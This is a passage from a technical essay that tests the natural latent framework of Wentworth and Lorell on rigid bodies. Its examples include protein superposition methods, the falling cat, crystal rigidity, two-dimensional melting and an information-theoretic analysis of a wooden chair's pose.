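Inside each domain, the structure is fairly stable. Kubitzki and de Groot (2008), in *The Atomistic Mechanism of Conformational Transition in Adenylate Kinase*, simulated the opening of the enzyme atom by atom and found only minute changes in the local folds of the chain. They describe the enzyme as behaving "like a rigid body with flexible domains". In the simulation, the LID moved outwards as well as turning, and only the last part of its opening, about 30°, was a pure hinge motion. Adding two hinge angles to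 the pose is therefore not enough to describe the enzyme's shape well.

The way in which the enzyme appears to move depends on the convention for its pose. Biologists usually superpose two structures by minimising the *root-mean-square deviation* (RMSD), the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms. This is the least-squares fit to all the chosen particles. MDAnalysis' *Calculating the root mean square deviation of atomic structures*, a guide to a widely used software package, applies it to a simulated path from the closed enzyme to the open one. It fits the whole backbone of each frame to the first frame, then measures how far each domain has moved:

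| Group of atoms | Residues | RMSD at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone | 214 | 6.8 Å |
| CORE | 146 | 3.5 Å |
| LID | 38 | 11.4 Å |
| NMP | 30 | 10.4 Å |

The CORE, described as stable in the guide, seems to have moved by 3.5 Å, but most of that motion comes from the fit. Squaring gives large distances much more weight, so the LID accounts for half of the total squared deviation with only 18% of the residues (own calculation). The fit rotates and shifts the whole enzyme, including the CORE, to bring the LID and the NMP domain closer to their original positions. If the CORE has a radius of gyration of about 15 Å, its apparent motion could correspond to a rotation of up to 17° (own estimate). If the fit used only the CORE, the CORE would stay almost still, and nearly all the motion would be in the LID and the NMP domain.

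In *Robust probabilistic superposition and comparison of protein structures*, Mechelke and Habeck (2010) measured this trade-off for GroEL, a large protein complex that helps other proteins fold. With an ordinary least-squares fit, the overall RMSD between its two shapes was 12.3 Å, and the RMSD of its equatorial domain, which barely changes, was 7.4 Å. With a fit designed to find the stable part, the overall RMSD rose to 15.6 Å, but the equatorial domain's RMSD fell to 1.3–1.5 Å. Fitting the equatorial domain by itself gives 1.2 Å, so the method identified the stable core almost exactly without being given its location.

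Both fits are valid. Mechelke and Habeck say that least squares is the physically correct choice when the structures are snapshots of a molecule vibrating about one shape. They demonstrate this with shapes of elongation factor G, a five-domain protein, that they generated from a single vibration. The least-squares fit correctly gave no overall rotation between the shapes, while the core fit treated part of the vibration as a movement of the whole molecule. For adenylate kinase, which changes shape when it binds other molecules, they consider the core fit more informative.

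### Giving flexible atoms less weight

Choosing a core by hand is subjective. Choosing it automatically is circular, because working out the pose requires knowing which atoms have moved within the body, and identifying those atoms requires knowing the pose.

Theobald and Wuttke (2008), in *Accurate Structural Correlations from Maximum Likelihood Superpositions*, solve both problems at once. They point out that least squares is justified only if all atoms vary by the same amount and independently of one another, and that proteins violate both assumptions. Their method instead looks for the poses, average structure, variances and correlations that together make the observed structures most probable. If the correlations are left out for simplicity, and atom i has a misfit dᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ along each axis, this means minimising

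$$\sum_i \left( \frac{|d_i|^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + 3\ln\sigma_i \right)$$

summed over all the structures. The first term divides each atom's squared misfit by its variance, so atoms in a floppy loop count for little. The logarithm stops the method from excusing every misfit by declaring all the atoms floppy. An opposite danger remains, since matching one atom perfectly and setting its σ to zero would make the sum infinitely negative. Theobald and Wuttke's program, THESEUS, avoids this with an assumption about how the variances are distributed.

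Suppose a protein has 100 core atoms that stay still and a loop of 10 atoms that moves 11 Å to one side. In an unweighted fit, the centre of the molecule moves by 10 × 11/110 = 1 Å, so every core atom appears to have moved 1 Å the other way. If the loop atoms typically vary by 5 Å and the core atoms by 0.5 Å, weighting by inverse variance gives each loop atom a hundredth of the weight of a core atom, and the shift drops to about 0.01 Å (own calculation).

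The unweighted fit also makes the core atoms appear to move together when they haven't moved at all. Theobald and Wuttke tested for this with 300 simulated structures whose atoms varied by different amounts but were uncorrelated. Least squares produced a strong pattern of false correlations, which persisted after they removed the five most variable residues. Maximum likelihood produced hardly any. When they repeated the test with strong true correlations, least squares produced much the same false pattern, while maximum likelihood recovered the true one. A badly chosen pose can therefore make mediation by a natural latent look worse than it is, because all the parts share the error in the pose.

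When all atoms vary equally and independently, the two methods give the same answer. This is roughly true of a vibrating molecule, but not of adenylate kinase. Mechelke and Habeck compared how well different assumptions explain the difference between its open and closed structures. Assuming equal variation for all atoms did far worse, by about 500 units of log-probability, than assuming a distribution that allows many small displacements and a few huge ones.

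Mukherjee and Hummer (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Distance Metrics Beyond RMSD*, turn the choice between the whole molecule and the core into a single adjustable length, σ. Their method balances a close fit against keeping the weights nearly equal, and the best weight for an atom is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{mean-square fluctuation}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 2 Å, an atom that fluctuates by 1 Å gets 78% of the weight of a motionless atom, and one that fluctuates by 6 Å gets about 0.01% (own calculation). A very large σ reproduces the ordinary fit, and a small one concentrates the weight on the most rigid atoms. Removing the most rigid group of atoms and repeating the procedure on the remainder can also divide a protein into domains. But the best value of σ depends on the molecule and the task, so the user must still choose a convention.

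Calmodulin, a protein involved in cell regulation, shows why no statistical method can remove the choice altogether. It has two similar domains joined by a flexible hinge, and superposing either one leaves the other pointing in many directions. Mechelke and Habeck's method converged on the first domain, whose structure was better defined, with an RMSD of 0.7 Å. With different starting weights, it converged on the second, with an RMSD of 1.7 Å. The first answer has the higher likelihood because the first domain fits more precisely, but that is no reason to treat that domain's position as the true position of calmodulin.

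### The falling cat

A cat dropped upside down lands on its feet, although it starts with no rotation and has nothing to push against. It turns over by changing shape. A rigid body could not do this, because with no torque on it, its angular momentum stays at zero, and a rigid body with zero angular momentum does not turn. Divers, astronauts and satellites can also turn by changing shape, and so can a simple two-dimensional body described in *The Square Cat* (Putterman, 2008).

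A crude model of a cat has a front half and a rear half that twist relative to each other about the spine. Stretching out the legs on one half triples that half's moment of inertia, which makes it harder to turn. The cat starts with its front legs tucked in and its rear legs stretched out.

1. It twists its halves 90° relative to each other. Zero angular momentum requires the tucked half to turn three times as far as the stretched half, so the front turns by +67.5° and the rear by −22.5°.
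2. It stretches its front legs and tucks in its rear legs. The legs move straight outwards and inwards, so neither half turns.
3. It untwists. The rear is now the easier half to turn, so it turns by +67.5° and the front by −22.5°.
4. It returns its legs to their starting positions.

Both halves have now turned by +45°, and the cat has its original shape again. Four rounds would turn it by 180° (own calculation). A real cat also bends its spine and is much faster. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) cites high-speed film from 1960 in which a cat turned over in an eighth of a second, while falling about eight centimetres.

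Wilczek shows that the total rotation depends only on the sequence of shapes the body passes through, not on how fast it changes shape. If the model cat untwisted without first moving its legs, it would go back through the same shapes and return to its original orientation.

*No Infinite Spin for Planar Total Collision* (2023), which uses the cat as an analogy for a group of moving masses, calls the net rotation of a non-rigid body "a rather subtle matter". The Tisserand frame illustrates this. The cat's angular momentum is zero throughout, so its Tisserand frame never turns, even though the cat ends the first round 45° from where it started. If the cat had instead been dropped at 45° and kept still, a photograph of it would look the same, but its Tisserand frame would be 45° away from the first one. The Tisserand orientation therefore depends on the body's history and cannot be determined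 from a single instant, even by observing every part of the body.

The other conventions need only the present positions of the particles, but for a cat they need positions from more than one part of the body. During the first twist, the front half passes through +45° while the rear half is at −15°. At the end of the round, both halves are at +45°, and the front legs are tucked in as they were during the twist. These two moments cannot be told apart from a photograph of the front half alone.

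## A solid that melts

The parts of a bent ruler or a twisting cat turn by different amounts, but each part is still solid. When a solid melts, even the small parts lose their shape. Wentworth and Lorell describe the reverse change, starting with a gas in a piston. Any small chunk of the gas is enough to find the temperature, pressure and density of the rest. The gas law determines the third quantity from the other two, so any two form a natural latent over well-separated chunks. If the gas cools until it solidifies, each small chunk is instead enough to find the position and orientation of the whole.

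Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a phase change alters which variables are natural latents, as well as their values. After the change, an observer has to compute a different function of each chunk than before. They treat this as the defining feature of a phase change. They also suggest that temperature and pressure are no longer a natural latent in the solid. This is right in that temperature and pressure no longer account for everything the chunks have in common, although the temperature is still the same throughout a solid at equilibrium.

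### Why the atoms of a crystal agree

The forces between copper atoms depend only on where the atoms are relative to one another, so the laws of motion are the same in every place and direction. Liquid copper has the same symmetry, because on average it looks alike everywhere and in every direction. A crystal has less symmetry, because its rows of atoms lie in particular places and point in particular directions, even though the laws don't specify which ones. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*.

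The usual account of how symmetry breaking makes solids rigid comes from the physicist P. W. Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). A crystal has less energy when its parts keep fixed relationships with each other, so it can respond to a push only as a whole. *Phil Anderson's Magnetic Ideas in Science* (Coleman, 2016) quotes a later book in which Anderson calls rigidity an action at a distance that is "not built into the laws of nature". Rigidity arises because the energy is lowest when the symmetry breaks in the same way throughout the sample, so that the rows of atoms in each patch continue those in neighbouring patches.

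The energies involved are large. Sliding the top face of the 1 cm copper cube sideways by δ = 1 nm, with the bottom face held still, takes an energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\delta^2 L \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-10} \text{ J}$$

where μ is the shear modulus and L the width of the cube. This is about 60 billion times k_BT at room temperature, so heat alone will never do it (own estimate). Moving both faces by 1 nm together takes no energy at all. In molten copper the resistance to slow shear is zero, and the top can drift any distance past the bottom. A patch of the liquid still gives some information about the atoms just beyond its border, because atoms cannot overlap, but it says nothing lasting about the placement of distant patches.

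Rigidity requires many atoms. Anderson points out in his lecture *Theoretical Paradigms for the Sciences of Complexity* (1989) that a cluster of a few thousand atoms can behave somewhat like a crystal, but its structure isn't really stable against fluctuations. Rigidity also requires low temperatures, and helium normally stays fluid down to absolute zero. In the 1972 article, he imagines an intelligent being made of gas, living on Jupiter, who might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium. A mind that had never encountered a solid would have little use for pose, but it wouldn't be a counterexample to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about minds in the same world.

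### The consensus direction of a magnet

The Ising model is a simpler case of the same kind. It is a large square grid of tiny magnets, each of which points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. When this influence is weak, distant regions of the grid are independent, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the natural latent is empty, meaning that it contains no information. When the influence is strong enough, most of the magnets end up pointing the same way, and that shared direction is a natural latent over distant regions. The regions have to be far apart because neighbouring magnets also affect each other in ways that the shared direction does not capture.

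The model has an exact solution, so one can calculate how redundant the consensus is. At a temperature 12% below the one at which the consensus disappears, about 96% of the magnets point in the consensus direction. Seeing a single magnet reduces the uncertainty about the consensus from one bit to 0.26 bits (own calculation). Seeing which direction the majority points in a large chunk reduces it to almost zero.

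An up-or-down choice is more stable than a position. A region of the grid that points the wrong way must have a boundary where neighbours point in opposite directions, and the energy of that boundary grows with its length. The atoms of a crystal can shift gradually, with each row displaced very slightly relative to the last. As Sethna explains, displacing the whole crystal takes no energy, so a displacement that varies slowly from place to place takes very little. These slow waves disrupt the crystal's long-range order in a single layer of particles, but not in a thick solid.

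### Crystals one layer thick

*Mermin-Wagner fluctuations in 2D amorphous solids* (Illing, Fritschi and colleagues, 2015) retells Rudolf Peierls's simple argument for why the number of dimensions matters. If each gap in a chain of particles varies independently by ξ, the distance between particles N gaps apart varies by √N ξ, which grows without limit as N increases. In three dimensions, many routes connect any two particles, so the variations along one route cannot add up freely, and the variation in their distance stays about as large as ξ. Two dimensions are the borderline between these two cases.

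The wave counting used for the copper cube gives the same answer. In the cube the total stayed finite because the 1/k² in each wave's mean-square displacement cancelled the k² in the number of waves. In two dimensions the number of waves is proportional only to k dk, which leaves dk/k, and the sum of that is a logarithm. For two particles a distance r apart in a layer with spacing a,

$$\langle |u(r) - u(0)|^2 \rangle \approx \frac{k_BT}{\pi}\left(\frac{1}{\mu} + \frac{1}{M}\right)\ln\frac{r}{a}$$

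where μ is the layer's resistance to shear and M its resistance to compression along one direction.

Orientation behaves differently. Halperin (2018) explains in *On the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem and its limitations* that the rotation a wave produces is its displacement multiplied by k. This introduces another factor of k², which suppresses the effect of long waves, so patches can stay aligned however far apart they are.

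Peierls and Lev Landau had the basic idea in the 1930s. Pierre Hohenberg, David Mermin and Herbert Wagner turned it into a theorem for superfluids and magnets in 1966, and Mermin extended it to the positions of particles in a two-dimensional crystal in 1968. *Spontaneous Breaking of Rotational Symmetry with Arbitrary Defects and a Rigidity Estimate* (2014) proves a weaker form of lasting orientational alignment in some models that allow almost every kind of defect.

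### Beads on a drop of water

Atoms are too stiffly bound to show the effect, so Illing and colleagues used plastic beads 4.5 µm wide. The beads sank to the underside of a hanging drop of water, where a few hundred thousand of them formed a flat layer. They contained iron oxide, so a magnetic field made them repel each other. The strength of the field set Γ, the ratio of the repulsion to the thermal energy, and the layer was a crystal when Γ was above about 60. A video microscope tracked the positions of about 3,000 beads to within about 50 nm, in a window of 835 by 620 µm.

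In the crystal, the beads' mean-square displacement never levelled off, whereas in a thick solid it would. Their displacement relative to their nearest neighbours did level off, and the directions of the lines between neighbours stayed correlated with their earlier directions. The crystal drifted out of place over long distances but kept its local structure and orientation. When the team repeated the measurements on a glass plate, 1 to 3% of the beads accidentally stuck to it, which was enough to suppress the drift.

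Illing and colleagues tested the logarithmic growth in simulations, not in the experiment. They simulated disordered layers of 1,000 to 16,000 hard discs and found that displacement rose linearly with the logarithm of the layer's width. They plotted the root-mean-square displacement, while the formula above uses the mean square, but over a fourfold range of widths either would look nearly straight. They knew of no direct measurement of the logarithmic growth in a crystal.

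One can estimate the size of the drift from the stiffness of such layers. Von Grünberg, Keim and colleagues, in *Elastic Behavior of a Two-dimensional Crystal near Melting*, tracked about 2,000 beads in the same kind of apparatus for two to three hours at a time. Well inside the crystal phase the measured stiffness matched a calculation for zero temperature, μ = 0.346 Γ and M = 3.806 Γ, in units of k_BT/a². At Γ = 100 the mean-square relative displacement is therefore about 0.01 a² ln(r/a). The beads are about 14 µm apart, which gives the following (own estimates):

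| Distance between two beads | Typical relative displacement |
|---|---|
| 10 spacings (0.14 mm) | 2.1 µm |
| 100 spacings (1.4 mm) | 3.0 µm |
| 500 spacings (7 mm, about the whole layer) | 3.5 µm |
| 3 × 10⁴³ spacings | 14 µm, one full spacing |

The last distance is far greater than the width of the observable universe. Illing and colleagues cite a similar conclusion for sheets of atoms such as graphene, which would have to be of cosmic size before anyone could detect the effect. So the theorem rules out perfect agreement on position in an endless sheet, but it hardly matters for any sheet that someone could make. Squaring the number of spacings between two patches doubles the mean-square displacement, which adds only half a bit of uncertainty per coordinate.

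Using larger patches doesn't help much with position. The dk/k contributions add up to a total that depends only on the ratio between the longest and shortest waves, so doubling both the width of two patches and the distance between them leaves their disagreement the same. In the copper cube, the same doubling reduced it by a factor of 1.4. Larger patches do, however, help a great deal with orientation. At Γ = 100, a square patch ten spacings wide is typically tilted by about half a degree relative to the whole layer, and a patch 100 spacings wide by about a twentieth of a degree. These tilts do not grow with distance, and in the elastic theory the tilts of separate patches are independent once the overall orientation is known (own estimates). Orientation is therefore close to a natural latent over patches of the layer, while position satisfies both conditions less well, so the numbers in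 a pose need not be equally redundant.

### Losing position before orientation

When a layer of beads melts, it can lose the two kinds of agreement at different temperatures. The cause is a defect called a *dislocation*, the end of an extra row of particles that stops partway through the crystal. In the cold crystal, dislocations come in tightly bound pairs whose effects cancel out. At the melting point the pairs separate. Counting rows from one patch to another then gives different answers along different routes, so a patch no longer determines the positions of distant ones.

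The crystal is still stiff when it melts. The theory predicts that its Young's modulus at melting, in units of k_BT/a², is exactly 16π, or about 50. Von Grünberg and colleagues found that the measured modulus crossed 16π at Γ = 60, the melting point. A crystal without dislocations would have a modulus of about 75 there, so the layer melts at two thirds of that stiffness (own calculation).

The next phase is the *hexatic* phase, a fluid in which the lines between neighbours still tend to point the same way. *Specific heat in two-dimensional melting* (2013) reports how the correlation between the orientations at two places depended on distance in an experiment with more than 100,000 particles. The correlation levelled off at a constant value in the solid, fell as a power of the distance in the hexatic phase, and fell exponentially in the ordinary liquid. At the boundary between the hexatic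 phase and the liquid, the power is −1/4, so a tenfold increase in distance leaves 56% of the correlation (own calculation).

Other layers melt differently. *Two-Dimensional Phase Transitions in Classical Systems* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that some go straight from crystal to liquid, while hard discs pass gradually into the hexatic phase and then abruptly into the liquid. It is still difficult to predict how a given material will melt. In three dimensions, position and orientation always lose their order together, so a copper cube melts without an intermediate stage.

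### How long the agreement lasts

A liquid briefly resists shear like a solid before it relaxes. Its relaxation time is its viscosity divided by its stiffness against very fast shear. Molten copper has a viscosity of 4 mPa·s and a stiffness of roughly 10 GPa, so it relaxes in less than a trillionth of a second. Glassmakers conventionally place the transition from liquid to glass at a viscosity of 10¹² Pa·s, and with a stiffness of 30 GPa the relaxation time is then about half a minute (own estimates). Over one second, an observer sees this glass as a solid whose patches all give the same pose. After an hour, the observer can no longer use the original geometry to relate one patch to another.

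The bead experiments show the same dependence on time. When von Grünberg and colleagues analysed only a third of their recording of a fluid layer, the layer's apparent stiffness differed by almost a factor of ten from the value for the whole recording. They warn that their formulas may not apply to fluids at all. For a crystal at Γ = 100, a third of the recording gave the same result as the whole.

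Illing and colleagues also made glasses, some from a single layer of beads of two sizes and others from beads suspended in a liquid in three dimensions. In the softer glasses, beads eventually escaped the cage formed by their neighbours, and the local arrangement and the orientations decayed together. In the stiffest glasses, the local arrangement barely changed before the experiment ended. A glass has no sharp temperature at which pose becomes a shared variable, so the answer that Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a phase change gives for glass depends on how long the observer waits.

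Atoms in a copper crystal also move around, by hopping into vacant sites in the lattice. This doesn't affect the pose, because the atoms are identical and the lattice stays in place. A glass has no lattice to preserve its geometry when atoms change places. Anderson's explanation of rigidity also doesn't carry over to glass in any simple way, because a glass has no regular rows to line up. He wrote in 1972 that glasses still raised questions of principle, and *Deformation of crystals* (2016) lists the nature of the glass transition as an open question.

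## A wooden chair tested as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell use a wooden chair, which keeps its shape for decades, to explain why people see a rigid body as a single object. In their explanation, the chair's pose is a natural latent over its parts at any one time, and its geometry is a natural latent over different times.

The pose and the geometry are defined over different parts. For the pose, the parts are pieces of the chair at one moment, such as the left front leg and the backrest at noon. For the geometry, each part is the whole chair at one moment, such as the chair on Monday or the chair on Friday. Measuring the chair on either day gives the same distances between its joints, so the geometry is redundant. If enough time has passed between the two days, the geometry also mediates, meaning that once you know it, the positions of the chair's pieces on Monday don't help you predict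 their positions on Friday.

How much time is enough depends on how often people move the chair. Suppose they move it once a day on average, each time to a random upright pose in a room four metres square. At a precision of one centimetre and one degree the pose contains 25.8 bits. If p is the chance that nobody has moved the chair since Monday, the two days share

$$25.8\,p - h(p) \text{ bits}$$

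beyond the geometry, where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether somebody moved it. After one day p is 37% and the shared information is about 8.5 bits. After a week p is 0.09% and about 0.01 bits remain (own estimates).

In Wentworth and Lorell's account, the chair is one object because it has both latents, and the less well their assumptions hold, the less useful it is to treat the chair as one rigid object. Two chairs strapped together in a removal van share a pose during the journey, but their joint geometry lasts only until somebody unloads them. The two latents also depend on each other, because without a lasting geometry nobody could learn the shape needed to work out the pose from one leg.

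This account leaves out sound and heat flow, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest the more careful wording that the pose is natural "given acoustics and temperature". They don't calculate either error for the chair, so the rest of this section does.

### Rounding the pose

Since an exact pose has no finite entropy, an observer has to round it before applying the redundancy condition. Keeping one more decimal digit in each of the six coordinates adds about 20 bits (6 × log₂ 10).

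Suppose the chair can be anywhere in a cube three metres wide, at any angle, and the observer rounds its pose to one millimetre and one degree. Each position coordinate has 3,000 possible values, which makes 3 × log₂ 3,000 = 34.7 bits. Measuring small turns about three perpendicular axes in radians gives the set of all rotations a volume of 8π². Dividing by (π/180)³ gives about 14.9 million distinguishable orientations, or 23.8 bits. The total is about 58 bits (own estimate).

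Rounding gives the pose a finite entropy, but two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and become different values. Suppose the chair has flexed slightly, so that its centre is 1,234.6 mm from the wall when estimated from the legs and 1,235.4 mm when estimated from the backrest. To the nearest centimetre, these estimates round to 123 cm and 124 cm. If the chair were 3 mm closer to the wall, both would round to 123 cm. If two estimates differ by d and the rounding step is w, a boundary lies between them with probability d/w, or certainly if d is larger than w. A 1 mm difference therefore produces different centimetre values 10% of the time and different millimetre values every time.

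To express this in bits, suppose that each part's estimate of a coordinate has a random error with standard deviation s = 1 mm, independent of the other parts' errors. For wide steps, the redundancy error is 2.6 s/w bits, as for the copper cube, or 0.26 bits at w = 10 mm. At w = 1 mm the formula no longer applies, because the estimate leaves several neighbouring values plausible. Calculating the redundancy error from their probabilities gives 2.1 bits.

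Centimetre rounding looks much better on this measure, but it makes mediation worse, because the parts still share the digits that the rounding removed, down to a millimetre or so. For steps several times wider than s, the information that two parts still share is about

$$\log_2\frac{w}{5.8\,s} + 3.4\,\frac{s}{w} \text{ bits}$$

The table shows both errors for one position coordinate of a chair that flexes by a millimetre (own estimates).

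| Rounding step | Bits in the coordinate | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 11.6 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 5 mm | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 cm | 8.2 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 10 cm | 4.9 | 0.03 | 4.1 |

Rounding the pose to steps of about five times the chair's flex keeps both errors near half a bit, so the chair's stiffness determines a sensible precision for its pose. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from the last few digits of precision.

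The copper cube has the same trade-off. Its micrometre patches had a tiny redundancy error because the pose was rounded to a millimetre, and a tiny mediation error because the observer knew the pose exactly, but no single version of the pose makes both errors tiny. Position estimates from two of those patches, for a point a centimetre away, agree to within a few nanometres, so the patches still share about 17 bits per coordinate after the pose is rounded to a millimetre (own estimate).

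### The cost of near agreement

Replacing rounding with a cleverer rule does not remove the problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects natural latents to a measure of common information that Péter Gács and János Körner published in 1973. This measure is the size of the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observations.

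For a chair that flexes, no such variable contains any information about position. If some function of the legs always equals some function of the backrest, the backrest function must have the same value for all the slightly different backrest states compatible with a given state of the legs. Each of those backrest states is in turn compatible with a range of leg states, which must also share that value. These steps, each a fraction of a millimetre, can be chained across the whole room, so the function is constant. The chain breaks only if the possible poses are far enough apart. A chair that always stands on one of eight marked spots, facing one of four walls, still has 5 bits of exactly redundant pose, because flexing cannot make one spot look like another.

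Exact redundancy is fragile even then. *Two classical answers* gives the example of a fair coin flip and a copy of it. If a fresh random flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the exactly shared information falls from one bit to zero, although the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

The next post in the same series, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how small the two errors can be together. It uses the looser version of redundancy, in which a part's error is the information that the other part would add about the latent. Call these errors R₁ and R₂. The chain rule for mutual information gives an identity that holds for any two parts and any latent:

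$$R_1 + R_2 = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + \epsilon_{med}$$

The redundancy errors thus add up to whatever the latent contains beyond the information that the parts share, plus whatever it leaves unexplained.

For normally distributed parts with correlation ρ, everything on the right has a formula. The parts share ½ log₂ 1/(1 − ρ²) bits. The simplest latent that explains all of their correlation contains ½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) bits. The difference is log₂(1 + ρ), which divides equally between the parts, so each has a redundancy error of

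$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$$

This error grows toward half a bit as the parts agree more closely. It drops to zero at ρ = 1, the case of an ideal rigid body, because each part is then a copy of the other. Every real chair has ρ < 1. Doubling the data on a biased die gave the same half bit.

Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error. If the latent leaves a correlation of r between the parts unexplained, the smallest possible redundancy error is ½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 + r). When the parts agree almost perfectly, the two errors balance at r = ½, where each is 0.21 bits. Rounding to 5 mm was about twice as bad. If all six coordinates of a pose behave this way and are independent, the best balance is about 1.2 bits of each error (own estimate). This limit is small compared with a 58-bit pose and affects only the last digits, which don't matter for deciding whether someone can walk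 past the chair.

### Vibrations across a joint

Besides their pose, the parts of a chair share vibrations. To look at these separately, suppose the observer knows the exact pose and an imaginary plane through the middle of the seat divides the chair into left and right halves. The halves still touch, so the atoms on either side of the plane push on each other.

A crude model of the wood is a cubic grid of atoms in which identical springs join each atom to its six neighbours. One can estimate the shared information in four steps:

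1. Describe the displacements in each layer parallel to the plane as a sum of waves running along the layer. In this model different waves are independent, so each can be treated separately.
2. Suppose someone held one layer in the shape of a wave. The displacement would fade by a factor e^(−κ) in each successive layer, quickly for short waves and slowly for long ones.
3. In thermal equilibrium, the same factor is the correlation between neighbouring layers. For each wave, the layers on either side of the plane therefore share −½ log₂(1 − e^(−2κ)) bits.
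4. Averaged over all the waves, this comes to about 0.05 bits per boundary atom for each direction of motion, or 0.15 bits for all three.

If the seat is 40 cm wide and 2 cm thick, the boundary has an area of 80 cm² and about 10¹⁷ atoms on each side. The halves therefore share roughly 10¹⁶ bits that the pose does not explain. This total is proportional to the contact area, so a cut through a leg 4 cm square would leave a fifth as many unexplained bits (own estimates).

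At the level of atoms, then, the halves of a chair are very far from independent given its pose. But nearly all of the information they share concerns atoms within a few layers of the boundary. As with the magnets of the Ising model, the remedy is to choose parts that are not in contact. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different choices of well-separated parts to give nearly the same latent. The parts need not cover the whole object, and *The Math* proves a version of their theorem that allows for other matter between the parts.

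Leaving out a strip of wood of width D along the boundary removes every wave much shorter than D. In the same model, what remains over a contact area A is about

$$0.1\,\frac{A}{D^2} \text{ bits}$$

A strip one millimetre wide reduces the shared information from 10¹⁶ bits to about 800, and a one-centimetre strip reduces it to about 8 (own estimates). The model treats the seat as part of a thick block, so it underestimates the slow bending of a thin board.

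### Large parts or small ones

Small patches far apart share even less information. In the elastic model of the copper cube, the positions of two patches of width ℓ at a distance r had a correlation of about 0.53 ℓ/r along each axis. For a small correlation c, the shared information is c²/(2 ln 2) bits, so the three axes together give about 0.6 (ℓ/r)² bits. Stiffness and temperature cancel out, so the result also applies to wood, at least for patches much larger than a wood cell.

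How well a patch determines the pose depends on stiffness. The table uses a shear modulus of 1 GPa for wood and the copper cube's formulas for thermal jitter, with a tilt error equal to the position error divided by ℓ (own estimates).

| Width of each patch | Error in predicting a point 50 cm away | Information shared by two patches 30 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits |
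| 1 mm | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ m | 7 × 10⁻⁶ bits |
| 1 cm | 4 × 10⁻¹³ m | 0.0007 bits |
| 10 cm | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ m | 0.07 bits |

Making a patch ten times wider makes the pose about 30 times more accurate and the shared information 100 times larger. If thermal jitter were the only concern, the small patches would be the obvious choice, because even the smallest in the table fixes the pose to better than a two-millionth of a millimetre. Even eight patches 1 cm wide, each at least 20 cm from the others, share at most about 0.04 bits in total across their 28 pairs (own estimate).

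Bending is a reason to choose large parts, as it was for the ruler. A part that contains a leg, a corner of the seat and a piece of the backrest shows how the frame curves, so an observer can correct for it. But in an object as small as a chair, parts that large have to touch or nearly touch.

Bending can also violate the assumption that the parts deviate independently. When someone sits down, their weight splays the legs and pushes back the backrest at the same time. If these deviations have a correlation of 0.9, the legs and the backrest share 1.2 bits per coordinate even when the pose is known exactly (own calculation). Making the patches smaller or moving them apart does not help, because the same weight bends both.

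If the parts are centimetre-wide patches on different legs and rails, an empty chair comes close to satisfying both conditions, apart from the error due to the last digits of the pose. An occupied chair needs larger parts or a larger latent.

### Temperature, motion and sound

A natural latent must determine everything that is redundant over the parts. This gives a quick way to find omissions. If each part is enough to work out some quantity T, and the pose leaves T uncertain, then the pose does not fully mediate. Rearranging the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable gives

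$$\epsilon_{med} \ge H(T \mid \text{pose}) - 2\,\epsilon_T$$

where ε_T is the redundancy error of T.

Let T be a chair's temperature, rounded to a tenth of a degree. If the temperature can be anywhere between 15 and 25 °C, T has 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits. In classical physics, the velocities of the atoms in a cube of wood one micrometre wide give the temperature to about a thousandth of a degree, so ε_T is about 0.03 bits. The chair's pose gives no information about its temperature, so the pose alone has a mediation error of at least 6.5 bits.

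Velocity has the same effect when someone is carrying the chair. If each of the three velocity components is between −1 and 1 m/s, and the observer rounds it to the nearest 1 cm/s, velocity adds at most 23 bits that the observer can learn from any sizeable part of the chair (own estimates).

These omissions arise only if the part variables include the atoms. Wentworth and Lorell's original statement is narrower and treats the pose of the chair as a latent over the *poses* of its parts. The positions and orientations of the legs contain almost no information about temperature. Describing the parts by their poses is more realistic for an observer looking at the chair from across the room.

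If the parts include the atoms, one remedy is to add the missing quantities to the latent, as with the gear's temperature. The chair's latent would then consist of pose, velocity, rotation rate and temperature.

The boundary of the object stays clear when temperature is added to the latent. When two pistons push against each other, their gases share a pressure but may differ in temperature and density, so Wentworth and Lorell find one latent over the pair and a larger one within each piston. Similarly, a chair that has stood in a room overnight has nearly the same temperature as the table next to it, but a different pose. Temperature is therefore a latent over the furniture, while pose and temperature together are a latent over the pieces of the chair.

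Only some shared quantities are worth adding. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) considers parts that share many normally distributed features, each with its own correlation between the parts. The mediation error the observer will accept sets a correlation threshold. The best latent includes every feature above the threshold and leaves the others out completely. The chair's temperature would be well above any reasonable threshold, but the leftover jitter of two centimetre patches 30 cm apart, with a correlation of about 0.02, would be below it.

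A quantity can be added to the latent only if it can also be measured from every part of the chair. Temperature may not meet this requirement, because heat spreads slowly through wood. If sunlight falls on the backrest, the backrest is warmer than the legs, so the chair has no single temperature to add. Heat takes about five minutes to even out through a board 2 cm thick and more than a day to travel along one 40 cm long (own estimates). Until the whole chair evens out, nearby pieces have similar temperatures, but distant ones may not.

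Adding the chair's vibration to the latent would also break redundancy. When somebody raps on the seat, some points on the frame hardly move, and a patch at one of those points gives no information about how strongly the rest is vibrating.

Wentworth and Lorell's other remedy is to condition on the troublesome quantity. Let B be background information that the observer already has, such as the map of temperatures or the strength and timing of the rap. The two conditions become

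$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i, B) \le \epsilon, \qquad I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda, B) \le \epsilon$$

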